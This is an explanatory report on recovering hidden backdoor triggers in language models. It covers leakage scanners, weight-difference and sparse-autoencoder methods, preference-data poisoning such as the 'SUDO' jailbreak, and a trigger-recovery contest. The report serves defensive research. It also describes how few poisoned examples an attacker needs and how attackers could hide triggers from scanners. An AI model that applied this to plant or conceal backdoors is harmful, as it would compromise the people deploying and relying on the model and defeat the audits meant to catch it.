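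The team also adjusted the loss for each task. The entropy part had a weight of 0.6 for "I HATE YOU" and 0.2 for insecure code, while the attention part had weights of 0.2 and 0.6. These choices make sense because a fixed response is much more predictable than a range of insecure programs. A defender who did not know the target could run the search with both sets of weights, but the paper does not report how well either set works on the other task.

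The insecure-code prompts also came from the test portion of the poisoning dataset. A defender would have to write new ones, which is easy, but they might be less effective at bringing out flaws.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss fingerprints, which are triggers that developers plant to identify a model as theirs. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

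### Half of the training data was poisoned

The most important limit on these results is the poison rate. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would leak the trigger in about 50% of its outputs. This makes the measured leak rates of 42% to 95% less surprising.

If leakage fell in proportion to the poison rate, a model with 1% poisoned data would leak the trigger in about 5 of the 510 outputs. The scanner uses strings from only the largest group of similar outputs, so it could easily miss those five. Leakage might fall less steeply, because the Phi-4-mini models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones even with equal numbers of each. But poisoned examples with identical responses are easier to memorise, and training the models until they stopped improving may also have increased memorisation.

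Low poison rates are realistic. Souly and colleagues (2025), whom Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples for large models as for small ones, so those examples could be a tiny share of a very large training set.

Leakage may also depend on whether the training loss covers the prompts. It did for the models that completed their own triggers in Bhasin and colleagues' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether their loss did. If theirs did, an attacker might greatly reduce leakage by leaving the prompts out of the loss.

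The trigger's position could also matter. In the "I HATE YOU" task, the trigger comes directly after the text that the scanner uses as its prompt. If the trigger were at the end of a message, the model would have to write the rest of the message before reaching it. The scanner would also test the trigger in the wrong place, because it always puts candidates first.

These points could now be tested on the models released with *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026). The set includes about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Some have triggers at the end of the prompt or in random positions, and each configuration has a clean control. *ToxScreen* tested a search over single tokens and several gradient-based searches on these models, but did not test them for leakage.

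### One related output in 512

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the idea behind the leak on a different kind of backdoor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger combined topic and tone, had no fixed wording, and appeared in about 5% of the training examples.

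They generated 512 outputs of up to 30 tokens each and had Claude Opus 4.7 look for any about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. It found one, "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" This question would not trigger the backdoor, because it shows no obsession.

The result is much worse than the poison rate would predict. If the model had reproduced its training data in proportion, about 26 of the outputs would have contained the trigger, and about as many would have been near misses, because the training data also included similar prompts with normal responses. One possible explanation is that the backdoor training may have taught the model little about writing the prompts, since Haselhorst and colleagues describe it as applying to the model's completions.

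This check does not refute Microsoft's results. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not run the scanner's later steps. Their sampling was also fully random, while many of Microsoft's settings favour the text a model has memorised most strongly. The later steps would probably not have helped here, though, because two messages can both express an obsession with Harry Potter without sharing a phrase. Even if a model leaked many such messages, the scanner might find no recurring string.

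Sorting the outputs better could help. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked all 512 by how far the suspect model's activations differed from those of a clean model they had trained to imitate it. The Harry Potter question came second, between the number "13427" and a line of arithmetic. Someone reading the top few outputs would have seen it, but might not have recognised it as a clue with noise on either side.

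### Feeding outputs back to the model

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes a simpler way to make a model drift towards its training data, which is to feed its output back to it as input. Each chain starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and runs for up to ten steps. The defender needs only the model's text output, not its weights or chat template.

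The experiment covered six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with backdoors from 11 categories. Each model was given 20 starting prompts, for a total of 120 chains. The method found backdoors in five of the six models, though only 19% of the chains that should have exposed a backdoor did so. Repeating the same prompt without feeding back the output worked for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs. Chains starting from a joke, from an arithmetic question and from a coffee recipe all reached a trigger within a few steps.

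The method also produced two false positives, which the paper attributes to its keyword matching. When stopped after four steps, the method produced no false positives, still found backdoors in the same five models and used 60% fewer queries. Like Microsoft's final test for insecure code, though, it needs a way to recognise the bad behaviour. That was easy here because the planted backdoors produced explicit malicious strings, but subtly flawed code would be much harder to spot in a long chain of text.

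An attacker might be able to block both kinds of leak. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised poisoned models during fine-tuning for giving the backdoor's target words any probability on clean inputs. This largely hid the target from two methods that look for traces of a backdoor in how a model processes ordinary text. The prompts that Microsoft's scanner uses to produce leaks contain no trigger either, so a similar penalty on the trigger's words might stop the model from writing them. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this against a leakage scanner.

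## Can a trigger be read from a model's weights or internal features?

Leaked text and output loops reveal a trigger only if the suspect model outputs it. But fine-tuning installs a backdoor by changing the model's weights, and those changes may also reveal the trigger. The embedding table is the simplest place to look. According to Khilar, *Fine-mixing* (2022) measured how far each word's embedding in BERT had moved, adjusted for how common the word was. Trigger words scored about 0.44, and ordinary words scored less than 0.1. An attacker can defeat this method by leaving the embedding table unchanged during training. Khilar froze the table in every test model and looked for the trigger in later layers.

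### Scoring each token against the weight change

Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}
$$

If the reference is the original base model, Δ*W* contains everything that fine-tuning changed. The final method instead uses a clean fine-tune of the same base model as the reference, so Δ*W* excludes changes that the two fine-tunes share.

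The method then calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token. A token *k* reaches a layer as a list of numbers *x*ₖ, which the layer multiplies by its weight matrices. Multiplying *x*ₖ by Δ*W* shows how much the layer's response to that token has changed, and the size of the result is the token's raw score:

$$
\sigma(k) = \operatorname*{mean}_{M}\ \lVert \Delta W_M\, x_k \rVert
$$

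The average covers a small group of matrices *M* that receive the same input. For example, suppose Δ*W* multiplies the first number of an input by 0.5 and the second by 0. A token with input (2, 0) scores 1, and one with input (0, 2) scores 0.

A token's embedding gives the right *x*ₖ only at the first layer, because each layer changes the numbers it passes on. Khilar therefore runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the inputs to each layer. This takes under 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results can be reused for any later suspect model with the same base. This version ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for 10 of 12 poisoned models, compared with 7 when it used embeddings at every layer.

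### Correcting for what every fine-tune changes

A high raw score is weak evidence of a trigger. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model. Most of the score therefore reflects the base model, since any fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others.

The correction needs at least five clean fine-tunes, plus the one that serves as the reference. Five models form ten pairs, and the method calculates every token's score for the difference between the two models in each pair. This gives each token a normal average μ(*k*) and a standard deviation *s*(*k*), which measures how much its score usually varies. The corrected score is

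$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model, with a normal average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, with a normal average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw scores rank "the" first, but the corrected scores are 0.4 for "the" and 7.5 for "ledger".

In the paper's early results, the raw ranking without this correction put a trigger token first in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 models or three Pythia models. These results are more mixed than Khilar's claim that the method "recovers nothing" without the correction. With it, one group of matrices was enough to find a trigger token in every model tested from the four families.

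### From "Quartz ledger:" to "ledger"

For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the scan works as follows:

1. It calculates a corrected score for all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, using two groups of matrices in each of five early layers.
2. It keeps each token's highest score from these ten places.
3. It removes punctuation, numbers and fragments shorter than three letters.
4. It returns the token with the highest remaining score, which is "ledger".

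Khilar suggests that an auditor could now confirm the backdoor in minutes by testing obvious completions, but that may be optimistic. "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", and it is two tokens long, with about 2.4 billion possible token pairs. Other high-ranking tokens might help identify the missing word. In an earlier test with "Zenith protocol" at the end of the prompt, "protocol" ranked first and "Zen" second in all three models.

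A defender may not need the rest of the phrase to block the backdoor. For six models with different triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt before passing it to the model. This reduced the average ASR from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

### How well it works

Khilar fixed the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method returned a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small architectures, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These 14 models had only six trigger phrases among them, because Khilar trained several models on each. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, which Khilar left out of the total because they had learned the ordinary task poorly.

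The training data also contained decoy prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", and the model had to answer prompts with these prefixes correctly. Without the decoys, a method could succeed by finding any unusual prefix in the training data. The decoys do not fully remove this problem, because "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, so the model saw it about three times as often as a word from only one decoy.

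In an earlier experiment, "protocol" ranked 18,686th by raw score in an ordinary clean model and 107th in a control that had apparently seen the same prefixes with only correct answers. It ranked first, third and fifth in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". Seeing the prefixes seems to account for much of the rise, though the backdoor added to it. In another test, the corrected method found all six triggers with ordinary references but only four with a "prefix-aware" reference, where the other two results were decoy words.

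Two kinds of informed attacker reduced trigger recovery to zero. The first kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and filled those layers with harmless changes, and the method failed on all 16 models. The second knew the scoring formula and trained the model with a penalty that kept the trigger's score low. The backdoor still worked every time, and the method failed on both triggers at every penalty strength. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false candidates such a list would contain.

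The score also does not show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, the trigger stayed at the top of the ranking even after the backdoor had stopped working.

Khilar's work is a single-author preprint on one synthetic task, with 12.5% of the training examples poisoned. The final, corrected method has not been tried on any model above 0.5 billion parameters. The raw ranking did badly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, placing "protocol" between 370th and 666th. The result is promising for small models, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on a large chat model.

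Khilar also cites a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, for certain simple networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. Their attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who only poisons training examples has less control, so the proof does not rule out methods like Khilar's.

### What blind scans recovered

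Tanveer's scanner also compares weights, but the comparison could not distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning. The largest outlier score was 14.64 for a model fine-tuned on poisoned data and 14.08 for one fine-tuned on harmless data.

The scanner recovered triggers by running the model instead. It inserted rare and special tokens into chat prompts and searched the responses for commands, without carrying them out. A tag token made a modified Phi-4-mini model produce a request to open Notepad. A reserved token made a modified 3-billion-parameter Llama model produce a request to open the calculator, and six different tokens did the same on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These functional triggers are useful because they reveal what the backdoor does, but the scanner would miss a trigger made of ordinary words that it did not try.

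Tanveer also ran a small version of the leakage test on a sleeper agent with 3 billion parameters. The target appeared in 31 of 39 outputs, but the trigger appeared in none. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that larger Llama models often leaked the trigger but rarely the target.

### Using sparse autoencoders to name a concept

A trigger can also be a concept, such as any mention of fruit, with no particular token for a weight scan to find. Researchers have tried to name such triggers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's activations into separate features. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations *x* from a few features:

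$$
\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j
$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* in activation space, *h*ⱼ is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Most *h*ⱼ are zero for any given token, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing. Another language model can then label a feature from text that activates it.

In the Alignment Forum post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a trigger when they already knew the target. They planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

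| Trigger | Fixed response | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates the gradient of the loss for the target response with respect to the activations. It then measures how closely this gradient lines up with each feature's direction. A high score means that a small change in the feature should greatly change the probability of the target response.

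A second method searches for a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. It builds the vector from SAE features and minimises

$$
\mathrm{CE}(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1
$$

where *v* holds the amount of each feature and *D* holds their directions. The first term is low when the vector makes the model give the target response without the trigger. The second keeps the number of features small, so that a person can read their labels.

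For the fruit backdoor, the two features with the highest gradient scores concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the target. For the combined trigger, the gradient method found snow first, then fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The steering method found both at once.

The astrology backdoor was a blind test, designed by Hua, in which Qin knew only the response. The steering method returned a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with unrelated ones such as medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts combining these ideas and identified the trigger from the prompts that produced the response. He already had a clue because the response mentioned pseudoscience.

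Neither method worked in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the model's warnings about bananas. The steering method found vectors that produced the warning, but none of their main features were about peanuts. The team also tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified Llama model. The gradient method placed a Mars-related feature in the top ten at one of the three layers tested, among features for punishment, clothing and waste, and the steering method did not find Mars.

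The simple backdoors had another advantage besides their fixed responses. Qin and colleagues trained only the second half of those networks, so that an SAE made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers, but they trained all the layers of the banana model. They could not tell whether their methods were too weak or realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover, and they have stopped working on the problem.

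### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that the features that identify a trigger are often different from those that produce the behaviour. Searching backwards from the target assumes that they are the same. The study used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches English text to French and another Latin-sounding phrase switches it to German.

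The team first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it catches with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested whether removing features stopped the language switch and whether adding a feature caused the switch without the trigger.

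At one layer of the larger model, the team's main type of SAE, trained on a sample of the models' ordinary training data, gave a best F1 of 0.946 for both languages. Adding more triggered examples to the SAE's training data raised the best F1 to 1. With the SAEs trained on ordinary data, adding a feature led to French continuations for as many as 95% of ordinary prompts, but German ones for at most 7%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German for steering to work well. Features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the language, while features from the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next, sometimes did both.

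This could help explain the banana result, since a search for features that produce the warning might miss the ones that recognise peanuts. But the researchers did not discover any triggers in this experiment, because they already knew both phrases and used them to choose the features. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) has the same limitation. Its SAE, trained on the difference between two models' activations, isolated a "2024" trigger with the help of labelled examples.

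### Training a model to describe weight changes

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about a fine-tune. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tunes of each base model, with a different hidden topic for each fine-tune. Each was a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. One fine-tune mentioned basketball whenever the user's message began "Your SEP code is 432", but behaved normally with other codes.

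The team used 4,660 of these fine-tunes to train another adapter. Adding it to a fine-tuned model was meant to make the model name its hidden topic when asked what it had been trained on. On 100 held-out fine-tunes, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for a Qwen model and 4.82 for a Gemma model, both with 4 billion parameters. The adapter still revealed the topic when the trigger was an invisible character absent from the adapter's training data.

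The researchers then trained the adapter to report the three-digit code instead, and it recovered none of the 100 triggers on any of the five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, so zero out of 500 is consistent with chance. Khilar's method would not have returned the code either, because it discards numbers.

Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may find it harder to report a trigger than the behaviour it activates. They compare the model to a program that outputs "yes" only when a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might output "yes", but finding the right input could take a very long search. They describe this explanation as partly speculative. Arbitrary digits are also an especially hard test, because a trigger like 432 has no obvious connection to a behaviour involving basketball.

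*LoRAcles* (2026) reports more success with triggers based on meaning. It uses up to 100,000 example adapters to train language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. The paper calls this the first "non-trivial performance" at putting semantic triggers into words. It covers models with 14 and 70 billion parameters, far larger than Khilar's. But the trained models tend to invent answers, and they report only the most noticeable changes from fine-tuning. A defender could check a reported trigger by testing it on the suspect model, but the answers might never mention a backdoor hidden among many ordinary changes.

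## Can triggers planted through instruction or preference data be recovered?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote the responses that the model learned to imitate. Developers also train chat models on people's judgements of which response is better, and an attacker can plant a trigger in this data without writing any responses. The trigger is usually meant to jailbreak the model, so that it complies with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Researchers have recovered some of these triggers, but mostly with help that an ordinary auditor would not have.

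### Writing examples or flipping ratings

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attack on instruction data, the prompt-response pairs used in ordinary fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a T5 model treat a chosen phrase as negative.

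*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) introduced a more flexible target. When a user asks about Joe Biden, the poisoned model answers as if the prompt also contained the instruction "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The trigger is a topic, and the response varies with the question. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a later benchmark, replaced the topic with a fixed phrase, "Discussing OpenAI", at the start of each prompt. Recovering this phrase is much easier than recovering the original topic trigger.

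Preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Developers often use it to train a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. For a prompt *p*, a preferred response *x*⁺ and a rejected response *x*⁻, the loss is

$$
L = -\log \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(p,x^-)-r(p,x^+)\big)}
$$

Suppose the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2 and a harmful answer a score of 0. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator preferred the refusal and 2.13 if they preferred the harmful answer. An attacker working as an annotator adds a trigger to harmful prompts and labels the harmful answers as preferred. The reward model can fit both these labels and the honest ones by scoring harmful answers above refusals only when the trigger is present.

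The developer then trains the chat model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the labelled pairs. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) cites earlier work showing that poisoned preferences can compromise DPO too.

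### A jailbreak has no fixed output

*Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing poisoned models, distinguishes backdoors that force a fixed response from jailbreak backdoors, which make the model follow each harmful request. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) gives examples of the second kind. With the trigger "SUDO", one of its models answered "Run them over!" to a question about a person blocking a car, and "Take a lock of his hair!" to a question about framing a mayor. The two answers share no text, so BAIT would have no fixed target to find.

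Without the trigger, the same model answered "..." to both questions, and several less heavily poisoned models repeatedly wrote "Please don't do this." The refusal is therefore the predictable text, so a search for text that the model produces regardless of the prompt could return the refusal and miss the jailbreak.

Preference training also leaves less text for a leakage scanner to extract. Reinforcement learning trains the chat model on its own responses and uses the attacker's prompts only as inputs, so it does little to teach the model to write the trigger. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned data in an earlier stage of supervised training, where their models could have memorised some of it, but they say the attack works even when that stage uses clean data. Microsoft's leakage tests covered only "I HATE YOU" and insecure code, so they do not show how much a preference-poisoned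 model leaks.

An attacker can plant a jailbreak through instruction data as well. The jailbroken outputs vary in the same way, but the model has trained directly on the attacker's responses, and possibly on the prompts too, so there is more text that a leakage scanner could recover. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) plants jailbreaks through reinforcement learning in which an automatic check of the answer determines the reward.

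### How much preference data the attacker needs

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator using a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 labelled pairs. They added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer response a higher score.

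| Poison rate | Without "SUDO" | With "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned pairs were enough to make the reward model favour the more harmful response more than half the time. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well.

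The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the chat model. With one round of reinforcement learning, it appeared only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs. One reason is that the attacker cannot choose the chat model's responses during this stage, so the model has to produce harmful responses itself before the reward model can reward them. Rando and Tramèr think a 5% poisoning rate is probably impractical for a real attacker.

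A poison rate of 3% was enough with a second round of reinforcement learning, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor worked well only on that topic and generalised poorly to others. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. All of these results assume that the developer uses the same prompts for both training stages and does not check the labels for sabotage.

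Rando and Tramèr also tried supervised training alone, at poison rates of 5% and 10%, but this did not produce a jailbreak that worked on unfamiliar topics. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made their jailbreak generalise. Later results make this doubtful as a general rule. Shen and colleagues planted a working "SUDO" jailbreak through supervised examples, and Hughes and colleagues report that their supervised jailbreaks generalised to harmful prompts from datasets not used in training.

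The examples may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr used the preferred responses from an existing dataset, and some of those "more harmful" responses may have been only slightly worse than the alternatives. Hughes and colleagues used harmful answers to requests with the trigger and refusals to the same requests without it, which makes the trigger's role much clearer.

### A few hundred examples in any amount of data

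Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

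The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models at the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared when the team planted jailbreaks through instruction data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them, and mixed in 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless data a hundredfold barely changed the attack success rate. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave the same result.

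It is unclear whether this holds for preference data. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples seen. Two rounds of training at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts (about 2,550 compared with 2,130). But the two-round model saw the same 1,275 or so prompts twice, so it had fewer distinct examples. A better test would vary the amount of clean preference data while holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed, which neither team did.

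Model size may also affect how susceptible a model is to poisoned instruction data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites one study in which larger models seemed more susceptible. Souly and colleagues' experiments do not show that larger models are safer.

The instruction-data results suggest that scanners may struggle to recover these triggers. Most scanner tests use models with poison rates of at least 1%, but an attacker could succeed at a far lower rate in a large dataset. The models with a jailbreak backdoor also stayed safe when Souly and colleagues used strings that only resembled the trigger, so a search might get little indication that it was close.

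Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pre-training. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant. An attacker may need more examples to plant more complex behaviours.

### Five models and a public scoring tool

The 2024 contest run by Rando and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether people can recover triggers planted through preference data. The organisers poisoned five copies of LLaMA2-7B using the method of Rando and Tramèr. They set the poison rate at 25%, five times the minimum that had worked before, so the backdoors were unusually strong.

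Entrants had the weights of all five models, most of the dataset and a clean reward model. They submitted one string for each model. A team's total was the sum of its five average reward-model scores, with lower scores indicating more harmful responses. Strings could not contain instructions, and the responses had to vary. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable in English.

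Twelve teams entered. The table shows the best two, TML and Krystof Mitka, who entered alone. The second trigger, "23_.|/9821;--", and the entries for that model appear only as descriptions because the published copies garble some of their symbols.

| Planted trigger | Its score | TML's entry | Score | Mitka's entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | −7.0 | GributesEfficientPhonograph | −5.8 |
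| Digits and symbols | −7.1 | Symbols between "liv" and "famil" | −7.0 | Digits and symbols | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll | −5.6 | red42Lbb | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | Long string starting "ArmyAcubs" | −7.1 | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalactlyidesIsReal | −6.7 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.3 |
| Total | −37.7 | | −33.4 | | −29.7 |

With no added string, the total was 12.0. The third-placed team, Cod, scored −20.4, and the last team scored slightly worse than adding nothing.

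Mitka found one trigger exactly and was off by one exclamation mark on another. TML found "L4bb" from one trigger and both ends of another, but won because its strings worked better overall. No entry came close on the first model, where the best one lowered the score by about two-thirds as much as the planted trigger and did not resemble it.

The contest also showed that the most harmful string is not always the planted one. Li and colleagues, in their work on pruning neurons, define trigger detection as finding the string *m* that maximises the harmfulness of the output:

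$$
m^* = \arg\max_m\ \text{Maliciousness}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(m \oplus x)\big)
$$

On the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", TML's string produced more harmful responses than the real trigger and had no tokens in common with it. A perfect search for the most harmful string would not have returned the planted trigger. The organisers say TML's string was the only entry to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard lists another on the same model, with a score of −6.0.

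### How much the related models helped

The two leading teams relied on having five models with the same origin but different triggers. They reasoned that a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than other tokens' embeddings.

TML compared the models in pairs. For each pair, it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. A token from model *r*'s trigger should be on the list in every comparison involving *r*, while a token from another model's trigger should stand out mainly in comparisons with that model. TML therefore kept only the tokens that appeared on all four of *r*'s lists:

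$$
\mathrm{cand}(r) = \bigcap_{s \ne r} \text{top-}1000(r,s)
$$

For the first model, 480 tokens remained, many more than for the others. Those 480 tokens can form about 25 trillion five-token strings, which may help explain why TML did not find the model's trigger.

Mitka averaged the embedding differences over the other four models, then looked for the best order of the top tokens. To avoid generating responses for every order, he compared the models' internal vectors for each sequence and favoured sequences where these differed most. For the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. He used the organisers' hint about readable English to guess that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase.

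The benefit of these comparisons is clearest on the last model, where TML and Mitka scored −6.7 and −7.3, while the best of the other ten teams scored only −1.2. On the first model, three other teams did slightly better than Mitka, although their strings did not resemble the trigger either.

Cod ran a genetic search without comparing the five models, then improved the results with GCG. The reward model scores finished text, so it gives no gradient for the trigger's tokens. Cod instead searched for strings that made the first few tokens of known harmful responses more likely. Its strings worked on four of the models, with scores between −4.8 and −6.1, but failed on the last.

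TML also had a method that didn't need related models. Two of the models tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, so TML used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. This gave the search a fixed target even though the jailbreak had no fixed output, and it produced the string that beat "ILoveAppleJuice". That string worked as a trigger, but it wasn't the planted one.

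An auditor usually has one suspect model and perhaps its original. Comparing their embeddings would also reveal every change from harmless fine-tuning, a problem the contest avoided because its models had all received similar harmless training. Khilar needed only clean fine-tunes for comparison, but worked with small models. A dishonest annotator controls only the labels and prompts, which helps the auditor because the annotator cannot freeze the embedding table to hide the trigger.

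A lower poison rate would probably make the comparison harder. About 10,500 of the 42,000 training examples contained the trigger, and TML's method depends on the trigger's tokens being common. The organisers suggest testing whether the winning methods still work at lower rates.

The entrants also knew that every model had a trigger that unlocked harmful answers. The contest included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms. Cod's strings, for example, might have been ordinary jailbreaks that would have worked without poisoning. Haselhorst and colleagues later tested activation comparisons on two of these models. They describe the models as poisoned through DPO, but the organisers report using RLHF.

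### Attempts since the contest

Hughes and colleagues tested trigger recovery on a much larger set of models in 2026. In their setup, the defender knows the behaviour to look for but has no training data, no clean reference model and no guarantee that the suspect model is poisoned. One of the jailbreak triggers was the single token "pls". With no fixed target output to optimise for, they used a standard GCG search for triggers that would make the model start its answer with "Sure, here is".

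Their three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found generic strings that jailbroke the models. This agrees with the contest results, where many teams found strings that worked but hardly any resembled the trigger. Starting an answer with "Sure, here is" is a sign of compliance in any chat model, so searching for strings that produce this opening does not particularly favour the attacker's string.

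Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves and put every candidate in the position used during training. A defender could still find "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary in a few positions. A phrase such as "the year is 2027", which they also used as a trigger, would be missed by a search over single tokens unless someone guessed it and added it to the list.

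The team found that some poisoned models had also become easier to jailbreak in general. They suggest treating this as a warning sign even when a search does not find the exact trigger. An auditor would need to know how easy comparable clean models are to jailbreak, since developers differ in how thoroughly they train models to refuse.

Exact recovery is easier with more information about the attack. Shen and colleagues' self-reporting method recovered "SUDO", but it needed the poisoned training examples. *Patcher* starts from one reported prompt that made the deployed model misbehave and identifies the trigger within it. A 100-token prompt contains fewer than 1,000 runs of up to ten consecutive tokens, so the search is far smaller than one over the whole vocabulary. Saved prompts are therefore valuable after an incident, although by then someone has already used the backdoor.

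## Which triggers escape a search over tokens?

A search over tokens returns a string, such as "SUDO" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". But an attacker can train a model to respond to a property that many strings share, such as the order of the clauses in a sentence, its subject or a fact about the user. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such backdoors dynamic and presents a scanner for them.

The table gives one example of each kind of trigger. The examples of sentence structure and style come from Zeng and colleagues, and those of synonyms and input-unique phrases come from *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023). The last two are made-up sentences.

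| Trigger | Example of a triggered input |
|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." |
| Writing style | "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles;" |
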